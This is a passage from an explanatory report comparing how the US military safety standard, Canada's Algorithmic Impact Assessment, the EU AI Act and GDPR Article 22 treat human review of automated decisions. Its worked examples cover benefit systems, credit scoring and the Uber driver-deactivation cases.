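Military safety specialists recognise that the standard needs work. Mutuel writes that current safety requirements are "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems". In 2024, the Army office was revising its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control authority and the level of rigor. Devoid and Middendorf argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that AI components need a specialised process in addition to existing software safety work.

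Mutuel also sorts AI systems by how they work with people: systems that assist a human, systems that team with humans, systems that make decisions humans can override, and systems that make decisions humans cannot override. The office expected to handle all but the last kind. Knowing that humans can override a system would not be enough to determine its control category, because an override is useful only to someone who can tell that the system is wrong and act in time.

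Some newer guidance exists outside the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online Pentagon course that teaches safety engineers about a criticality index for AI and machine learning functions, and about evidence that developers have completed AI-specific level-of-rigor tasks. A more advanced course was still in development. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announces separate guidance for uncrewed systems, which covers AI and the human-machine interface.

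Revision E is still in force. Tran and colleagues reported in 2022 that revision F was under development, and Mutuel listed AI and machine learning among its planned topics. But DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe a Pentagon working group that had not yet decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards. A technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing text. The only update so far was Change 1, issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. A standards catalogue still listed that version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current in June 2026, and the revision history in its entry for an older edition, NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), showed nothing newer in September 2026.

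Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a proposed system for military and contractor staff to report AI incidents, including cases where an AI system could foreseeably have caused unintended harm. If the reports also recorded whether an operator noticed the fault and had time to act, engineers could start replacing assumptions like Smith's one in 1,000 with measured rates.

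## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decision systems

Canada's federal departments rate their own decision systems by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels, which determines whether a human has to make the final decision. The questionnaire is compulsory under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government manages itself. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 and updated the questionnaire to match.

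### Systems that only assist an officer

The directive covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a permit, refusing a benefit and hiring a public servant all count.

The directive applies even when an officer makes the decision, unlike some laws elsewhere. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that recommend an approval or denial, score a client, or just summarise a file for the officer. Software is exempt if it needs no judgement, for example if it only checks whether an applicant has reached an age set in regulations. The directive also excludes national security systems and some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces.

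Adding an officer can therefore reduce a department's duties only by changing the score.

### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. There are 65 risk questions in six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
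| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system in Level I (little to no impact). Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

Because the points are added, severe harm alone does not put a system in a high level. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems would get some of those points, but the approach is very different from TÜV Austria's, where the worst consequence sets the level.

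Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 62 points (80%), it deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction is the same for any score from 62 to 77, and there is none below 62.

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions, knowing less about a system can make it look safer. The US military standard does the opposite and records a higher risk when developers have not done the required analysis.

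### The points for human involvement

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has three risk questions about what the system takes over from people:

- whether it makes the decision itself (full automation) or supports an officer (partial automation)
- whether its decisions or assessments require judgement or discretion
- whether it does something that no human currently does

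These questions probably have little effect on the level. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an earlier version of the tool, partial automation added 2 points and answering "no" to the other two questions added none, while using data from multiple sources added 4. Two points are about 1% of today's maximum score.

The choice between full and partial automation is also crude. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a system that triages work permit applications and can find applicants eligible, while officers make the final decision. If such a system can only find applicants eligible and sends everyone else to an officer, its mistakes should rarely cause anyone to be refused a permit. But the questionnaire counts it as partial automation, the same as a system that recommends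 refusals.

For mitigation, the earlier version gave 2 points if a human could override the system and 1 point if the department logged overrides. The 2025 text drops the override question but keeps the logging question. It also asks whether staff have been trained on automation bias. That may be a better question, since a person who trusts the system too much will not use an override. But it asks only whether the training took place, and such training only partly helped the students in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

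### How safeguards can remove the human

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level. The table shows some of the main duties in the 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human must decide | Human must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
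| Explanation to clients | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out the amendments proposed before the 2025 revision and keeps the dividing line between Levels II and III. It adds that at Levels I and II, humans take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At Levels III and IV, they must also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

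Suppose a department builds a system to assess applications for a disability benefit, and the system scores 90 points on the risk questions. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, where an officer must make every final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then in Level II and may make final decisions without an officer, even though a wrong refusal would harm an applicant just as much.

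The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II if its original score is between about 86 and 99, roughly the bottom third of Level III. None of the 62 mitigation points has to come from a human check. The department can miss up to 15 points and still qualify, so it could probably skip both the override log and the automation bias training.

Adding a human can lower a system's class on the Krafft-Zweig matrix, whereas in Canada documented safeguards can lower a system's level and so let a department remove the human. If the department had described its benefit system as partial automation, it could switch to full automation and complete a new assessment. The switch would raise the score, but the system would stay in Level II unless the increase exceeded about nine points, which seems unlikely because all 20 impact questions together are worth only 52.

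The deduction is defensible if the other safeguards protect applicants better than an officer would. Reviewers can add more errors than they correct, as they did in the first section's example of a bank with a good model. A department that tests its data, monitors the results and offers a quick appeal might well make fewer lasting mistakes than one whose officers approve whatever the system recommends. The deduction also gives departments a reason to build these safeguards.

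However, most of the mitigation questions are about whether a process exists, not how well it works. For example, a department gets credit for having a documented process to test its data for bias, even if the tests are poor. Departments also earn some points for things that every system must have anyway, such as monitoring and a way to challenge decisions. They earn others for publishing information such as the bias-testing process or the system's data, so reporting can help them earn the deduction.

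A fairer rule might keep the deduction for duties such as approval and peer review, but use the score before the deduction to decide whether a human must make the final decision. Alternatively, a department could use test cases to show that its system makes fewer mistakes alone than with an officer. Departments do not currently have to make this comparison.

### Safeguards that the level requires

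Safeguards that the directive requires at a given level do not change that level. If Level III requires an officer to make the decision, the officer's involvement does not move the system to Level II. This rule avoids the double counting that Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework allows.

But the scoring rules do not seem to prevent a department from adding a required officer and then being reassessed at a level that does not require one. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Each new assessment describes the system as it is at that point, so the level can change. A department that first planned full automation might therefore add an officer to comply with Level III and then report partial automation. If the system was only just in Level III,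 the lower score could move it to Level II, which does not require the officer.

### An unemployment benefits model in Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's assessment covers a model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. This creates about 300,000 pieces of work a year, a number that rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model looks at older claims and predicts whether recalculating would increase the benefit, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

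The system got 30 risk points, which put it in Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. It also got 29 mitigation points, including 3 for having an override and logging its use. Level I required no peer review, notice to claimants or special approval.

The department classified the model as partial automation. That describes the cases officers look at, but the cases the model closes itself are nearer to full automation. Staff check a random sample of these and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. If they sampled one closed case in 20, they would find at most about 5% of the wrongly closed cases, plus any that claimants asked about. So *d*, the first section's term for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, would be very low however careful the staff were.

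Employment and Social Development Canada says the model accurately identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. This could mean that 90% of its "no change" predictions are right, in which case one in ten closed cases should have led to a different benefit. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case readers can't tell from the figure how many closures are wrong. The department describes the worst case as a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose case the model marks as unchanged. It still rated the economic impact as "little to no impact", which added only 1 point, and answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable.

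These answers may be reasonable if the amounts are small and claimants can easily get mistakes corrected. An outside reviewer could still fairly question them, but the department did not need one at Level I.

### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems. The online questionnaire stores the answers only on the user's computer, and according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for an earlier version, departments are welcome to use it as many times as they need. Repeated use helps designers find changes that would make a system less risky, but it also lets a department find out which answers would put the system in a lower level.

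At Level II and above, experts have to check the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to begin by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies, they should not continue until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest.

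The questionnaire's weakness is that its score determines whether anyone reviews that score. A department that wrongly places a Level III system in Level II still faces a reviewer who might notice, but one that wrongly places its system in Level I avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. Requiring a short outside check of every Level I score would close this gap, though it would add work for departments with simple systems.

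Reviewers also have limited evidence about human oversight. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* asks whether the department has identified specific points for human intervention. A department can identify these points without knowing how many errors its officers correct.

### Publication as a reporting duty

Departments must publish the final assessment on the government's open data website, in English and French, before the system goes into use. The timing of publication was a known problem, and *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, recommended requiring it before launch. For systems at Level II or above, departments must also publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it.

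Publication does not change the level by itself, but it makes self-scoring easier to challenge. Anyone can read the unemployment benefits assessment and see that the department counted a model that helps close cases as partial automation. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also shows when departments change their records. For example, the immigration department released its assessment for study permit extensions in November 2025 and modified the record in March 2026.

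The 2023 text also requires departments to tell the people affected, at Level II and above, that a system will make all or part of a decision. The 2024 proposal extends this to every level. Under the proposal, when a department refuses someone a benefit, its explanation should also include how officers used the system's output. An applicant could then argue on appeal that the officer had simply accepted a wrong recommendation.

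Published scores can also give false reassurance. A reader might take "Level I" to mean that someone has shown the system to be safe, when it may only mean that the department gave low-scoring answers. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that scores can mislead if they contain errors or people misread them, and reports that the Treasury Board team calls its assessment process a work in progress.

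Results from systems in use would be more informative. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming" during the fourth review, from 2024 into 2025. The 2024 proposal would also require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems.

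## The EU AI Act and the exemption for systems that do not influence the decision

In Canada, a department scores fewer risk points if it leaves the final decision to an officer. As the European Commission reads the EU AI Act, leaving the decision to a person does not lower a system's risk class. A provider can keep a system out of the high-risk class only by limiting what the system does.

### Why a reviewer does not change the class

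The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, where EU product law requires a third-party check. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes selecting job applicants, scoring a person's creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

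The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply these rules. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a legal briefing from 12 November, still called the guidelines a draft. They will not be binding, but regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

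The provider defines the system's intended purpose, which, as the law firm Freshfields points out, the Act bases on instructions, sales materials and technical documentation as well as on what the provider declares. A provider that advertises a chatbot for screening applicants therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service. The provider also has to determine the class before launch, so it can't wait to see how customers use the system.

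Under the draft guidelines, a system's risk class depends on its purpose and area of use, and adding a human reviewer changes neither. In the first section's example, a bank's model went from making credit decisions to supporting a loan officer. Both versions evaluate people's creditworthiness, so both are on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission writes that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Every high-risk system must have human oversight, much as in TÜV Austria's scheme.

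### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. Such a system is assumed not to materially influence the decision, meaning that it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision. The provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

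| Condition | Example that may qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions | Checking officials' past eligibility decisions for unusual patterns | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
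| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The second condition is hard to apply. Under the draft guidelines, an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, yet flagging an error in a finished refusal is mainly useful if someone might then reverse the refusal. Presumably a system meets the condition if it points out a problem and leaves the official to solve it, but not if it supplies a new answer.

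Under the third condition, a human check does help to lower the system's risk class. The system may prompt a change to a completed human assessment only with "proper human review". The European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the material behind the original assessment as well as the system's output. This describes a useful check better than the Krafft-Zweig matrix does. However, the condition depends on what the provider intends, so a provider can claim the exemption without measuring how often reviewers reject false flags.

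None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, so the bank's model would be high-risk even if its output had very little influence on the decision. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

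A system can lose the exemption for profiling people other than those the decision is about. The draft describes a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. The tool could qualify under the third condition, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it loses the exemption.

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into small modules that each perform an exempt task. The European Commission would judge the modules together if their combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. It applies the same rule to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A procedural module stays exempt only if it is separable and does not feed into the output that influences the decision.

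### A benefits office, from filing to recommending

Suppose a company sells a benefits office a system that files documents, then adds functions until the system recommends whether to approve each claim. The table applies the draft's general conditions to each function as if the company sold it separately. A regulator might disagree with some of the results.

| Function | Likely result | Reason |
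|---|---|---|
| Files documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Shows the officer the law and internal guidance on this benefit | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Summarises the claimant's file | Unclear | Depends on what the summary selects and concludes |
| Labels medical letters "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | Judges the value of evidence |
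| Predicts whether the claimant is too ill to work | High-risk | Profiling |
| Recommends approval or refusal | High-risk | Specific recommendation in the case |

The exemption no longer applies once the system evaluates the claim or the evidence for it. A summary that only lists the date and sender of each letter is close to an index and can still be exempt. But a system that writes that the file contains "no evidence of reduced mobility" has assessed the evidence, and an officer in a hurry may not open the letters. Canada's directive avoids this question by covering both summaries and recommendations.

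Once the company connects the filing module to the module that recommends outcomes, the whole system is high-risk, even if an officer approves every recommendation. The system would no longer be high-risk if the company removed the recommendations and every other evaluation of the claim.

Whether a system is exempt can also depend on the order of work. If the officer finishes assessing a claim and the system then flags that similar claims had a different result, the system may qualify under the third condition. To qualify, it must not propose a new assessment or profile anyone, and a person must properly review each flag. This order may also reduce automation bias, because the officer has to form a view before seeing any output.

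An exempt system can still cause a wrong refusal. If the filing module puts a doctor's letter in another claimant's folder, the officer may refuse the claim for lack of evidence. The officer is unlikely to correct this mistake because nothing in the file shows that the letter exists. The share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects (*d* in the first section) could be close to zero for this kind of error. The draft guidelines accept that some risks may remain after an exemption.

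### Reporting as the price of exemption

A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, but it must document the decision before launch. The European Commission expects the document to cover four things:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system would otherwise be high-risk
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people.

Regulators can ask for this document at any time. Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to check the database before buying.

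The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this registration but shortened the form. It removed the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system was available, both of which the 2024 Act had required. Providers must still state which condition they rely on. An outsider can therefore learn from the form that a company calls its benefits tool "preparatory", but not why. Canada's departments, in contrast, have to publish their full assessments.

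Article 80 is the main safeguard against false claims. It lets market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, evaluate an exempted system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. To use this power well, authorities need a way to notice doubtful exemptions, and the summary of grounds would have been an easy one.

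### Logs, incidents and the conformity assessment

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks, document it, and test its accuracy and robustness. The system must also log events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the benefits office's logs record both the recommendation and the officer's decision, an auditor can calculate how often officers override the system, but not how often those overrides are correct.

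Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), so it should not lapse for a discriminatory refusal just because an officer signed it.

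The 2024 Act gives providers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents after becoming aware of them, ten after a death, and two for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under *Article 73*, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

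None of this applies to exempt systems. If the filing module loses medical letters across a whole region, its provider has no duty under Article 73 to report it. The exemption therefore also removes one source of evidence that the system should not have been exempt.

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess the conformity of their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits. According to the text on EUR-Lex, only biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies, the outside assessors that member states designate. A biometrics provider can still assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant EU standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure.

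If the company calls its benefits system exempt, it checks its own reasoning. If it calls the system high-risk, it still checks its own compliance, but against many more requirements, and it must have evidence for each. This self-assessment is weaker than the mandatory outside assessment that Cihon and colleagues expected from the Commission's White Paper.

### What Article 14 asks of oversight

Article 14 sets out the human oversight that a high-risk system needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current legal text, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

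- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Most of these are abilities, and none obliges the overseer to examine every case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) therefore classes Article 14 oversight as a human on the loop, someone who can intervene but doesn't take part in each decision. GDPR Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, seems closer to requiring a human in the loop. The paper argues that well-designed supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than a person who is merely present in each decision. This is plausible, because a supervisor who investigates a sudden rise in refusals could correct more mistakes than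 an officer who signs every refusal.

Few laws mention automation bias, and the Act is right to name it. But awareness of the bias is a modest goal, since teaching students about it only partly helped in Skitka's follow-up experiment. An officer who knows about automation bias still needs the time and information to disagree with the system.

The Digital Omnibus also softened a related duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but according to the text on EUR-Lex, they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

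Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to someone's arrest or deportation, so broad use of the exception would remove much of the rule's value.

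The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two work independently. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, like the loan officers in the first section. If their errors are independent, both miss a false match in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, so together they catch 64%. They also reject about 4% of true matches instead of 2%, which seems acceptable if it avoids wrongful arrests. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and just agrees, the pair still catches only 40%. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's follow-up, so the 64% figure needs testing before anyone relies on it.

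### Proving that oversight works

The Act requires *effective* oversight without defining how effective it must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) would have an assessor confirm that an operator can take control at any time. For recruitment tools, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens and whether the overseers have adequate training. Satisfying these checks would rule out some bad arrangements, such as a recruiter having no way to restore a rejected applicant, but the recruiter could still never correct a ranking.

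Gaube and colleagues set a higher standard, under which oversight has to reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces. An assessor would therefore need to estimate *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, as well as *d*. Someone also has to decide what result is good enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that no ground truth exists for "safe enough". The measurement is still worth making, but the threshold should be set openly, as regulators do for many other risks.

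European standards may supply part of the answer. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one officially recognised by the EU, authorities presume that its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. In August, the German standards body DIN published a draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list includes a clause on "Testing for automation bias", which goes beyond Article 14's call for awareness. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. The reaction-time clause addresses the same problem as the US military standard, which gives no credit for an operator who cannot act before the accident.

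If the final standard sets no pass mark for the automation bias test, a provider might find that overseers accept most wrong outputs, record this in its files and still claim to comply. The standard could instead require the provider to show that review reduces the total harm from errors.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the others were still in development. In the meantime, providers can use non-binding advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

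### New dates and old systems

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules for the uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

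The Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the text on EUR-Lex, this condition applies to the type and model, not the individual copy. If a company sells one copy of a credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

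This could leave a gap in human oversight. Suppose a bank bought that model and later dismissed half the officers who reviewed its output. The decisions might get much worse, but the model's design would probably count as unchanged. The deadline is firmer for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which would include the benefits office's system. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

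### Self-assessment against overregulation

Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because a provider saves money by deciding that its system is exempt and nobody has to approve the decision. Canada has a similar problem at its lowest level, where a department's own score can spare it an outside review. The EU has the advantage that its test concerns what a system does, which a regulator can often check from the manual or a demonstration. It is harder to misdescribe a tool that recommends refusals than to lower a questionnaire score by a few points. Borderline functions such as summaries are easier to misdescribe.

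Critics of overregulation can answer that the exemption is already very narrow. Under the European Commission's reading, an employer gets no credit for having excellent reviewers, and a system that officers often overrule is subject to the same duties as one they always follow. Companies may respond by dropping useful advisory functions. EU lawmakers accepted part of the complaint about cost. In legislation, they now describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", although they attribute this more to late standards and slow national preparations than to the requirements themselves. They also treat shorter registration as proportionate, since exempt systems should not pose a significant risk.

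That last argument holds only if providers classify their systems correctly, which registration is supposed to help people check. Restoring the summary of grounds to the public database would add little work for providers, because they have to write down their reasoning anyway. The objection about excellent reviewers is stronger, but a provider that wants its reviewers to count in its favour should first have to show that they correct more harm than they cause. Neither Article 6 nor the draft guidelines offers a way to show this.

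## Laws that apply only when no human really decides

Under the EU AI Act, good reviewers do not lower a system's risk class, but under some other laws human involvement can exempt a system from duties altogether. These laws include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a New York City law on hiring tools and California's new privacy rules. The organisation using the system usually decides, at least at first, whether its staff do enough to qualify for the exemption.

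### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are online recruitment without any human intervention and automatic refusals of online credit applications.

An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

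If a loan officer really makes each decision, these duties don't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Article 22 doesn't specify how much the officer has to do. Slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, quote guidelines from the EU's data-protection regulators. Under these guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the result and takes other factors into account. The slides add that the human intervention must not be merely symbolic.

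### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

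The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that defence. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- An organisation makes a decision. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did, because it was automated profiling.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

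The score was therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Involving a person at the bank did not exempt SCHUFA from Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain its scores because it didn't make the lending decision, while the bank could not explain them because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated them.

Under the judgment, a score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks often lent to people with low scores, the same calculation might fall outside Article 22.

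That finding cannot show whether the banks reviewed applications badly, because a careful bank could also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if low scores predicted default very well. This uncertainty made little difference to OQ, who needed an explanation of the score either way. It matters more when a court has to decide whether a particular employee's review was real.

### Uber's two reviewers

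Two Amsterdam courts examined such a review after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court in 2021 that its software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

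In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied with Uber's description of its team's work. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used that conversation to make a final decision.

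The drivers asked for information about the decisions, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused it to three of the four. The evidence was insufficient for the fourth. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, notes that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

Requiring two reviewers to agree does little to show whether either of them looked for evidence that the software was wrong. The appeal court was right to want examples, because Uber had the records of its own team's work, while the drivers had no way to show what happened in an office they never dealt with.

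The same court ruled on two related cases that day. One concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, its pricing and its ratings. The other was against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. Here the court also had to decide whether the automated processes affected drivers enough for the law to apply, and it found that several did. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) concludes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information across the three cases.

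Regulators have since imposed much larger financial penalties. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French authority, had received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The compliance training company VinciWorks reports that Uber's system could temporarily deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority objected that Uber deactivated drivers without a meaningful human assessment first.

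### The proposed amendment

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Its version lists when organisations *may* make solely automated decisions. It also clarifies that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

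A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, restored the wording "right not to be subject". It moved the point about contracts into a recital, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticizes the draft for also leaving the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, to specify criteria for these decisions. But both versions contain the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so neither would settle how much human review is enough.

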